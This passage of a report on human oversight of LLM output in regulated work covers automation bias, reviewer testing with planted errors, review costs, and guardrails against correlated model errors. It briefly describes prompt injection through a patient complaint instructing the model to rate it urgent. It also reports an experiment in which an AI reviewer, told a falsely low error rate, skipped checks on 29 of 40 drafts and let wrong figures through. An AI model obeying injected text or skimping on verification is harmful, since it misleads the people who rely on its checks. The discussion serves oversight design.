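Suppose that nobody could spot 60 of the 300 errors from the screen, perhaps because the patient left out a crucial fact, and that each reviewer misses one in eight of the other 240. Each reviewer still misses 90 errors, and together they miss about 64, which includes the 60 that neither could spot. The second reviewer therefore catches about 26 of the 90 errors the first missed, rather than the 63 expected from simple multiplication.

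In a classic software study, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It is unknown whether people who check LLM output miss the same errors as often, but examples of errors that got past two qualified readers are easy to find. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. The lawyer who filed it did not notice, and neither did the trial court, which relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated.

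The second reviewer is more useful if they see neither the model's rating nor the first reviewer's, because their judgment is no longer independent of a rating they have already seen. Giving them different evidence helps even more. In the example, a second reviewer who looks only at the same screen cannot find any of the 60 invisible errors, but one who phones the patient might.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

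Reviewers can also sign off on decisions they have barely examined. In the best-known example, Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used an ordinary matching program rather than an LLM. The program compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match, the program marked it for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained while working with The Capitol Forum, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

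At that speed, all 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

If the former employees are right, the doctors could have caught a wrong denial only by luck, because they had seen nothing that could contradict it. One patient had to appeal the denial of a $350 blood test all the way to an independent reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary. Complaints would have revealed few such errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

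Each month, Cigna gave its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled, which rewards speed and does not measure accuracy. Cigna could have used the same records as a warning, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a doctor did read the file, since it may have been open on the screen while the doctor was doing something else.

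### How to run the review

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for LLMs and found that proposals for human oversight often fail to specify who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. A written procedure for the complaint system could settle these points as follows:

1. A qualified reviewer opens the complaint and the related records. The screen does not yet show the model's rating or rationale.
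2. The reviewer chooses a severity class and saves it.
3. The software reveals the model's class. If the two agree, the class takes effect.
4. If they differ, the reviewer goes back to the complaint, chooses the final class and notes the reason.
5. The software stores the three classes, the reason, the time spent, the reviewer's name and the version of the model.

This makes the model a second check whose mistakes cannot influence the reviewer's first judgement. It also saves less time than the model was meant to save, because the reviewer does most of the classification by hand. A company that cannot accept this for every case could use the procedure for a random share and compare the results with those of reviewers who see the rating first. If the reviewers who see the rating first agree with the model much more often, and are wrong more often when they agree, the differences are a measure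 of automation bias at the company.

The reviewer should see the patient's own words before any explanation from the model. Green cites studies in which explanations failed to improve people's use of algorithms and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. For long documents, software can point the reviewer to the places that need attention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) does this by highlighting facts that a summary leaves out and claims that the source does not support.

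Reviewers also need the authority to reject a rating without asking permission. Some public bodies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, which matter when false alarms are common, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. A company can balance the effort by asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agrees.

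Reviewers need as much time as a careful review takes. If a reviewer needs 14 minutes for each complaint, a manager who expects 60 a day allows only about half the necessary time, even if the written procedure stays the same.

Researchers have tested some of these measures, though seldom in routine work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a traffic light and an accuracy score for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).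 The traffic light is a technical control, since it uses other models to flag recommendations, so a company without such a control should not expect the same gain.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Asking reviewers whether they like a new tool is therefore a poor way to evaluate it.

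| Measure | How far researchers have tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Experiments with predictive algorithms, cited by Green | Better joint decisions |
| Accuracy information and a traffic light | Randomised trial with 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher |
| Spelling out requirements and assumptions | User study of people checking AI agents | Faster and more confident, but no more accurate |
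| Explanations of the output | Several studies | No consistent benefit, and sometimes more trust in wrong output |
| Training in AI's weaknesses | Trial with 44 trained physicians and no untrained group | Wrong advice still lowered scores |
| Authority to override | Studies of judges and others who already have it | Not enough alone, as many overrides are wrong |
| Written reasons and supervisor approval for overrides | In use, but Green lists them as needing evaluation | Unknown |
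| Rotating reviewers to limit fatigue | Proposal by Mitchell and colleagues | Unknown for LLM review |

### Qualifying reviewers with planted errors

In most companies, a reviewer qualifies by completing a course. Drapeau argues that nobody can be "AI qualified" in general, because the qualification holds only for one person using one version of one system for one task. If any of these changes, the company has to consider whether its evidence that the reviewer is qualified still applies. A reviewer who reliably catches wrong severity ratings has not shown that they can catch a wrong root cause in an investigation, even if the same model produced both.

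The test should contain specific faults. Besides invented references and altered facts, Drapeau suggests causal claims that the evidence does not support, and output that goes beyond the model's intended use with no notice that it does. For the complaint system, the test would include reports of the wrong tablet that carry a plausible "low" rating.

The test conditions can be modelled on those for vial inspection. Shabushnig (2022) lists recurring themes in the FDA's inspection findings, including that companies must requalify their inspectors periodically, deal with fatigue, and qualify inspectors under the same conditions as routine inspection. A reviewer who finds every fault in a quiet room on a Monday morning may miss some on a Friday afternoon after reviewing 25 complaints.

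A company can also plant errors in the daily work. It takes old complaints whose correct ratings are known, gives them wrong ratings and mixes them with the new ones. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are. The software has to track these cases and remove them after the review, so that a planted "low" never reaches the real queue. The company can also mix in old complaints with correct ratings to measure false alarms.

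The more errors the company plants, the more precisely it can estimate a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 35 out of 50, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. Planting 50 errors a year for each of six reviewers means planting 300 in total, as many as the model produces itself. This adds a lot of work and doubles the number of errors reviewers see, which may keep them more alert than the real errors alone would. That effect has not yet been tested in the review of LLM output.

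Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. People who invent wrong ratings tend to choose obvious ones, while the model's real errors may seem plausible to reviewers. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the model's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. If reviewers miss 45% of the model's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and in the running example they miss 135 errors a year instead of the expected 90. The remedy is to plant errors that the model made during testing.

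To check their vial inspectors, drug makers also reinspect a sample of the accepted containers after inspecting a whole batch, as *USP Chapter &lt;1790&gt; Visual Inspection of Injections published* describes. Similarly, a second person can classify a random sample of reviewed complaints from scratch. If reviewers miss 90 errors a year, a sample of 500 will contain four or five, and the second person may find three. Three errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they can reveal a type of error that nobody thought to plant.

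The company must decide in advance what happens to a reviewer who scores too low. A low score may mean that the reviewer needs training, but if all six reviewers miss the same planted errors, the problem is probably the screen, the time allowed or the task. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers monitoring operators the harder part of draft *Annex 22*'s approach, because most teams have far more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

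### Checking the ratings in bulk

Only the comparison between sites exposed the fault at Bhandari's packaging site. Even a well-qualified reviewer would probably have approved the ratings there. The tool asked the employee a few questions about each incident and proposed both a rating and text for the corrective action, so every "low" or "medium" came with a sensible-looking file. Planted errors might not have revealed the fault either, if the company had drawn them from the sterile plant the developers had in mind.

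A company can make such comparisons before anyone suspects a problem. Suppose 10% of deviations across all sites are high-risk, and one site has reported 60 deviations, none rated high-risk. If the site were like the others, the probability of this would be 0.9 to the power of 60, or about 0.2%. With only ten deviations, it would be about 35%, so a small site may need months of data before a pattern can be distinguished from chance.

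A gap like this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because packaging may produce fewer serious incidents than sterile filling. To check, someone who hasn't seen the tool's ratings can use the original reports to rate 30 of the site's deviations. If several are high-risk, the company has to correct the tool and recheck every rating it has already approved for that site.

The same comparison works across languages and versions of the model. It should include the reviewers' decisions as well as the model's, since a reviewer who never disagrees with the model, or whose average review time has fallen from 14 minutes to two, may have stopped reviewing. The company has to choose the groups carefully, because the comparison can't detect a fault that affects them all equally. If the tool had under-rated deviations at every site, a comparison between sites would have looked normal,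 and the company would have needed ratings from before the tool was introduced to notice the change.

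## What full review costs and when it cancels the gain from automation

Comparing ratings in bulk takes a few hours a month, but reviewing every case takes thousands of hours a year. A company that introduced an LLM to save labour needs to know whether reviewing every case cancels that saving.

### The break-even condition

Full review saves time only if checking an output, and correcting it when necessary, takes less time on average than doing the task by hand:

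**r + p × d × c < h**

Here r is the time to review one output, c is the time to correct one error, and h is the time to do the task by hand. As before, p is the model's error rate and d is the detection rate. Reviewers correct only the errors they notice, so corrections add an average of p × d × c to the time spent on each output.

In the running example, a careful review takes 14 minutes and corrections add about 0.3 minutes (0.03 × 0.7 × 15). The total is 14.3 minutes per complaint, compared with 20 by hand. Over 10,000 complaints, the company spends 2,386 hours instead of 3,333 and saves 947 hours, or 28%.

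Almost all of the remaining work is review, so a better model would hardly reduce it. Even a perfect model would save the company only another 52 hours a year. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes this limit as a ceiling on speed, equal to the time the work takes by hand divided by the time spent instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its output. For the complaints, the ceiling is 20 ÷ 14, or 1.43 times the speed of working by hand.

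The condition does not cover quality. A model that was wrong 55% of the time would still save a little time, although reviewers would miss 1,650 wrong ratings a year.

It also leaves out some costs. If reviewers object to 10% of the correct ratings, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and spend 15 minutes on each objection, they lose 243 hours. Measuring the reviewers' performance takes another 70 hours to review 300 planted errors and 167 hours to reclassify a sample of 500 complaints from scratch. That leaves about 470 of the 947 hours, worth some 20,000 euros at 43 euros an hour. If the software, its validation and its maintenance cost more than that each year, the company loses money.

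### What a four-minute skim saves

Suppose the reviewers skim each complaint in four minutes and catch 40% of the errors instead of 70%.

| | By hand | Careful review | Skim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per complaint, with corrections | 20 | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| Hours a year | 3,333 | 2,386 | 697 |
| Hours saved | – | 947 | 2,637 |
| Errors escaped | Not measured | 90 | 180 |

The skim appears to save 2,637 hours, almost three times as many as careful review, but 1,689 of those hours (64%) come from checking less, which lets 90 more errors escape.

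Lijo proposes judging such an exchange by its break-even defect cost, the harm per extra error at which a time saving stops being worthwhile. Here the company saves 18.8 hours, worth about 800 euros, for each extra error. If an escaped error does more than 800 euros of harm on average, the skim costs more than it saves.

Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task they expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. The saving was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, longer than the task took without AI.

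A fair comparison also needs the error rate of the old process, which, as Drapeau observed, most organisations have never measured. If employees working by hand misclassified 400 complaints a year, even the skim would be faster and more accurate. If they misclassified 50, careful review would let through 40 more errors a year than the old process did, and the company would save about 1,000 euros of labour for each additional error.

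### Outputs that are quick to check and outputs that are not

Checking is quick when the reviewer can compare the output with one specific item. A reviewer can check a batch number copied from an email in seconds by finding it in the email. Checking a quotation is similarly quick if the reviewer has the source open.

A summary takes longer because the reviewer has to look for what it leaves out. Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to read a long complaint file and 20 to summarise it. A reviewer who wants to catch omissions has to read the file as well, so with five minutes for the summary the review takes 65 minutes, and the LLM has saved at most 15 out of 80. A reviewer who reads only the summary finishes in five minutes but cannot notice that it omits the patient's second tablet. (These figures are invented too.)

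Checking a proposed root cause can take as long as finding it. If an LLM attributes crumbling tablets to damp storage, an investigator has to examine the storage records, the tablet press and the ingredients, because the explanation could fit the storage records and still be wrong. The LLM has saved the investigator some writing and perhaps suggested where to start.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying it, and treats slow feedback as one thing that makes verification harder. The tablets are a good example, because the company may need months of production to learn whether it fixed the right fault.

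One document can contain all these kinds of output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) considers a lawyer who uses AI to draft a court filing and must check whether a quotation is faithful, whether an argument overstates its authority and whether the analysis is sound. An average review time for the whole filing would hide that most of the work is in the last two checks.

### Measured effects on working time

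AI-drafted replies to patients have saved clinicians little or no time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital who answered 919 messages over 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each message, and clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. They had to review a draft before sending it.

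| Median time | Blank reply | Reply that kept at least a tenth of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

The extra reading cancelled out the faster writing, so the difference in total time was well within chance. In 57% of the replies that began from a draft, clinicians kept less than a tenth of the draft. They chose when to use one, so the messages answered with and without a draft may have differed. Replies based on drafts were longer, with a median of 54 words against 34 for the others.

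An earlier American study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, also found, across 10,679 replies, that physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly every draft and that time savings were inconsistent, though many felt less burdened.

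Results are better for AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In the randomised trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 physicians used one of two scribes or neither for two months. Physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect in those visits may have been larger. They reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

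DAX Copilot looked much better at Stanford's emergency department. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 encounters and found that documentation took 72.6 seconds (28%) less per encounter with the scribe. Work after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds. Physicians decided when to use the scribe and tended to choose younger and less urgent patients. The study adjusted for such differences and ran several checks for hidden ones, but a randomised trial is still stronger evidence. The setting and software version may also explain part of the gap between the two studies.

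Measuring only scribe users before and after adoption can overstate the time a scribe saves. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Non-users' time in the same setting fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe may account for only 0.2 of the 0.5 minutes saved.

Larger studies still find modest savings. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) describes an observational study at five American academic institutions that found about 13 to 16 minutes less computer work per eight-hour session but did not assess the quality of the notes. In a randomised trial summarised in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, clinicians saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day without producing worse notes.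 This is the most useful scribe result for a regulated company, because a time saving alone could come from less careful checking.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, estimates the time saved across a wider range of work. On 220 tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. The estimates assume that an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task if it is not good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to an expert's 39% of the time, which made the process 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. With GPT-4o, whose work they preferred 12.5% of the time, the process was slower, at 0.87 times the speed.

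Under these assumptions, a model's work must be good enough about 28% of the time for the time it saves to equal the time spent on review. These models are old, and a current one would do better. If experts accepted 80% of its work, the process would be about 2.1 times as fast. Even a perfect model as quick as GPT-5 would make the process at most about 3.6 times as fast, unless experts reviewed faster.

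The assumption that failed work must be redone is pessimistic, since an expert can often repair a draft. But *GDPval* also assumes that reviewers never miss anything, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Results can also change quickly as the tools change. Lijo reanalysed a randomised study by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on average when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In METR's follow-up later that year, returning programmers were about 18% to 25% faster with AI, but only nine had returned and METR warned that the sample was selective.

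### Whether a company can have both productivity and oversight

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that full review cancels the gain from automation for much of what police forces want LLMs to do. In their account, older, purpose-built AI produces a score, and the officer adds context that the software lacks without having to check how it reached the score. An LLM that writes an intelligence summary does the officer's own analytical work. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the LLM was redundant, or work it out, which means "replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform".

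The first half of this dilemma is too strong. A physician who has just seen a patient knows what the note should contain, but a scribe can still spare them the typing. The complaint reviewers save 28% even though they read every complaint, because confirming and recording a rating takes less time than choosing one from scratch. A severity class is also a short answer with a measurable error rate, unlike the open-ended analysis that Relins and Birks are mainly concerned about.

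The second half is better supported. Reviewing a root cause repeats most of the investigation. Even for complaints, the company can raise its saving from 28% to 79% only if reviewers skim. The 28% saving also depends on the company accepting the 90 errors that careful reviewers miss. If catching nearly all of them took 20 minutes per complaint, the saving would disappear.

Relins and Birks also object to reserving strict oversight for "high-stakes" uses, which is how many organisations hope to keep review affordable. An incident summary may look like routine administration, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child needs protection. A company that allows five minutes for checking a summary therefore has to control how people later use that summary. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of LLMs until there are ways to evaluate them for specific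 tasks.

Lawyers have had a similar argument. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the net benefit of AI is often negligible because lawyers' duties to the court require them to verify more as they use it more. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion evidence, that lawyers check everything anyway, including their juniors' memos, and that editing is faster than writing. Slaw gives no timings either. A reader commented that an invented case takes especially long to check because the lawyer has to keep looking for something that does not exist.

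Evidence from other work partly supports both positions. In *GDPval*, reviewing work took 27% as long as producing it. But GPT-5 saved only about 11% of the time once experts had redone the failures, and the Dutch hospital saved no time.

Slaw's point about existing checks can greatly change the estimated time savings. Suppose the drug maker already has a second employee spend 10 minutes checking every manual classification. The old process then takes 30 minutes per complaint, and replacing it with the LLM and one careful reviewer cuts that time by 52% instead of 28%. But only one person would then read each complaint instead of two, so the company should compare the errors that go undetected under each arrangement before switching.

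Faster drafting may lead people to produce more documents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) warns that the burden of checking court filings could grow even if AI invents fewer citations, because people will file more documents. Using an LLM to sort patient complaints would not increase the number of complaints. But if a company used an LLM to write reports, with the same times per item, a 40% rise in the number of reports would cancel the entire saving.

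Others defend review by arguing that people and LLMs together do better or more consistent work. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which analysts who worked with LLMs to summarise security incidents did so more consistently and with less effort. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI took 119 seconds longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on reasoning.

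Such a gain can justify a review that saves no time. If a reviewer takes the usual 20 minutes to classify each complaint before seeing the model's rating, and one complaint in ten needs another five minutes to resolve a disagreement, the company spends 83 hours a year more than it would by hand. This extra time costs about 3,600 euros. If an error does 1,000 euros of harm, the model only has to help prevent four errors a year to cover this cost. Consistency alone would not be enough. The tool at Bhandari's packaging site, for example, consistently rated serious deviations too low.

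### How throughput targets turn review into approval

A company may buy an LLM on the promise that it will cut the work by 70%. At that rate, each complaint should take six minutes, so a manager sets a target of 70 complaints in a seven-hour day. A reviewer who takes 14.3 minutes per complaint would need almost 17 hours to meet the target.

The reviewer can meet the target by approving ratings without reading the complaints. With a 3% error rate, about 68 of the 70 approvals will be right. The other two may cause trouble weeks later in another department, if anyone traces them. The reviewer looks productive to the manager, while a colleague who still reads every complaint looks slow. The reviewer also learns from experience that skipping the check is usually safe.

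The company may then make the change permanent by planning next year's staffing from the skimmers' times. If it does, it will provide 697 hours, enough to review only 29% of the complaints carefully, and reviewers who want to follow the written procedure will no longer have time to. Cigna's monthly scorecards, which counted the cases each doctor handled, carried the same risk.

Exaggerated claims about a model's accuracy can have a similar effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check figures in drafts of short financial briefs against company filings, and told it how long each check would take and how much harm an error would do. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked something in every draft, and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and a wrong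 figure got through in 22.5% of all 40. Under the values Lijo had set for time and harm, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, and the reviewer was responding to costs stated in its instructions. But a human reviewer with a daily target and a vendor's brochure has similar reasons to check less.

Penalties can counteract this pressure. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers continue to check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who submit invented citations, which makes skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Within a company, managers can report the share of planted errors each reviewer catches alongside the number of cases handled. They should also base the target on the time reviewers needed when they passed their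 qualification test, not on the saving in the business case.

### A better model makes each caught error more expensive

As a model improves, reviewers read the same number of outputs to find fewer errors. The table shows careful review of four versions of the complaint model, assuming that reviewers still catch 70% of the errors, although they may become less attentive when errors are rare.

| Error rate | Errors caught a year | Review hours per error caught | Review cost per error caught | Hours saved compared with working by hand |
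|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 3.3 | 143 euros | 825 |
| 3% | 210 | 11 | 476 euros | 947 |
| 0.3% | 21 | 111 | 4,762 euros | 995 |
| 0.03% | 2 | 1,111 | 47,619 euros | 1,000 |

When the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, escaped errors fall from 90 to nine, but the company saves only 47 more hours. It also pays ten times as much for each error its reviewers find. If an average error does 1,000 euros of harm, full review is worth its cost only at the higher rate, although the law may still require it at the lower one.

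Reviewers may respond by checking less, and Lijo models what would happen if they did so rationally. A reviewer who weighs time against harm stops looking when another minute is too unlikely to reveal an error. With a better draft, the reviewer reaches that point sooner, but the chance that an error remains is the same. Lijo concludes that a better LLM "makes the work faster, not cleaner" until it is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Lijo assumes that reviewers know the error rate and adjust their checking smoothly, but the AI reviewer Lijo tested checked either everything or nothing in 96% of its reviews.

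In another case Lijo ran, Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 20 briefs without errors, and the reviewer checked every line and made no corrections. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

Companies therefore have a strong financial reason to remove the reviewer once a model is good. Casoria and colleagues simulated the use of LLMs in security operations centres, where analysts sort alerts about possible attacks. Most configurations lost money once they counted the time analysts spend checking output and redoing what the model gets wrong. In the most favourable conditions, the best models could justify an investment of about 10% of the centre's operating costs. Eliminating rework raised this to 20%, and letting the models work without people raised it to 80–90%. The simulation assumes that the final output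 stays as good as the analysts' own work, which a company would have to demonstrate before it removed them.

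## Technical controls that can take over part of the review

A company can drop part of its human review only if something else stops the errors reviewers would have caught. Bechmann and Albrechtsen arrange the available controls in seven layers that roughly follow a case from the incoming text to the decision. Each layer should make up for weaknesses in the others, and a company chooses layers according to the risk. The framework includes no performance figures, so the evidence for each layer has to come from other work.

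### Input guardrails

The first layer checks the complaint before the model reads it. Software can look up the batch number in the company's records, have patients fill in a form instead of writing freely, and turn away messages that aren't complaints. It can also measure how closely a complaint resembles those in the company's tests and send unusual ones to a person. This comparison might have exposed the fault at Bhandari's packaging site within days, because reports from that site lacked the sterile plant's vocabulary.

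Complaints come from outside the company, so they can expose the model to prompt injection, where it follows text in its input as if it were an instruction. Zhou (2026) warns of this risk in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. A complaint could, for example, include an instruction to rate it as urgent. A filter can catch known patterns, but carefully worded prompts still get past the safety training of current models.

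Input guardrails cannot stop the model from misjudging a complaint that looks ordinary. For example, a patient may report that this month's tablets look paler, give a valid batch number, and use the same words as hundreds of test cases. The complaint passes every input check, but the model can still rate it "low" even if the pack contains the wrong drug.

### Retrieval of trusted documents

The second layer searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, such as the definitions of the severity classes and a note that the tablets got a new coating in March. This makes the model less likely to invent a definition or treat an expected colour change as a defect.

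Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or an outdated version, or when the model misreads the right passage. In *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, a September 2026 interview in Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch argues that a company has to control every step, from the choice of documents to the generated answer. He would test such systems statistically, as drug makers already test visual inspection.

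The interview gives no error rates, so a company has to measure how often the search finds the right passage and how often the model applies that passage correctly. If the search succeeds for 95% of complaints and the model applies the passage correctly in 98% of those, one of the two steps fails on 690 of 10,000 complaints, though some of those ratings would still be right. The company can avoid search failures for short documents, such as two pages of severity definitions, by putting the whole document in every prompt.

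### Model selection and fine-tuning

The third layer is the choice of model, based on the supplier's documentation and the company's own tests. Choosing one good model can work better than combining several. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5% right, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't have told which model to believe without already knowing the answer.

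Fine-tuning, the fourth layer, could use examples labelled by experts to train the model to treat any unexplained change in a tablet's appearance as serious, a company convention that an outside model's training data would not include. Fine-tuning also copies mistakes in the examples. If the experts regularly underrated complaints about injections, the model will learn to underrate them too, and a test set labelled by the same experts won't reveal the problem.

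If these two layers cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, the model makes 100 errors a year, and full review misses 30 of them instead of 90. But neither layer identifies which complaints contain errors, so the company still has no basis for choosing which to review.

### Output guardrails

The fifth layer checks the finished output, sometimes by exact comparison. If a patient's email mentions batch 4471 and the model writes 4417, software can stop the case because 4417 does not appear in the email. Looking up 4417 in the company's records might not catch the error, since it may be another real batch. The comparison with the email can also fail if the patient mentions two batches, so the software should send those cases to a person.

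A format check is just as exact. However, neither check catches a plausible but wrong severity class, because no company record contains the right class for a new complaint. The other output guardrails can only estimate whether the class is right.

#### Confidence thresholds and repeated runs

A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence, because a person sees only the complaints below the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, another type of AI judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. A threshold would have let those errors through without human review, and a second opinion from an LLM would have confirmed nearly all of them.

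A company can also run each complaint through the LLM several times and flag it if the answers differ. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, collected in sets of 50 answers to the same question. The majority answer was right more often when more of the answers agreed with it, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident without being more accurate.

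*When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Three LLMs were asked to select genes that met a statistical threshold, a task that ordinary software can do. They gave almost the same answers on every run, yet some of those answers had no gene in common with the software's list. Repeated runs can reveal only errors that vary between runs. If the complaint model repeated half of its 300 wrong ratings on every run, this check could flag at most the other 150.

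#### A second LLM as judge

A second LLM can judge the first model's answer or rate the complaint from scratch. Bechmann and Albrechtsen accept this only as a supplement in GMP, because two models can share weaknesses.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) supports their caution. Three LLMs classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring, a task that resembles sorting complaints. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers human raters had settled on. A company that looked only at agreement between models would overestimate how often they were right.

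Breeden, in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, is more optimistic about LLM judges in finance and insurance, and attributes most shared bias to vague questions. Breeden proposes that staff list statements that are true of any compliant message, rather than ask a second LLM whether a message is "ethical". The second LLM compares sampled messages with each statement, and a person reviews the doubtful messages. For complaints, one statement could be that the rationale mentions every physical change the patient describes.

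Precise statements probably help, but the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also had written criteria. Jev's developer had warned that it may read negation and a statement's scope too literally. The researchers told the LLM judges to pay attention to both, but the judges still repeated Jev's confident errors.

### Why two models make the same mistake

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they can acquire the same misconceptions. A complaint can also mislead any model that doesn't know the company's unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* considers both explanations, along with literal reading and a reluctance to give top scores, but cannot separate their effects.

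*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

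Buying the second model from another vendor may therefore help less than expected. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced an auditor from the Qwen model family with one from the Gemma family, and the audits did not become more independent of the Qwen judge they were checking. The large Qwen model's errors overlapped more with Gemma's (0.78) than with those of a Qwen model of a different size (0.52), on a scale where 1 means that two models are wrong on exactly the same claims.

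### How much correlated errors weaken a second check

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On 1,000 items, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

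Kohli uses a standard formula to convert the number of judges, k, into the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

**Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)**

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.79, which suggests that their errors overlapped less. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because any mistake that most of them shared would have counted as the right answer.

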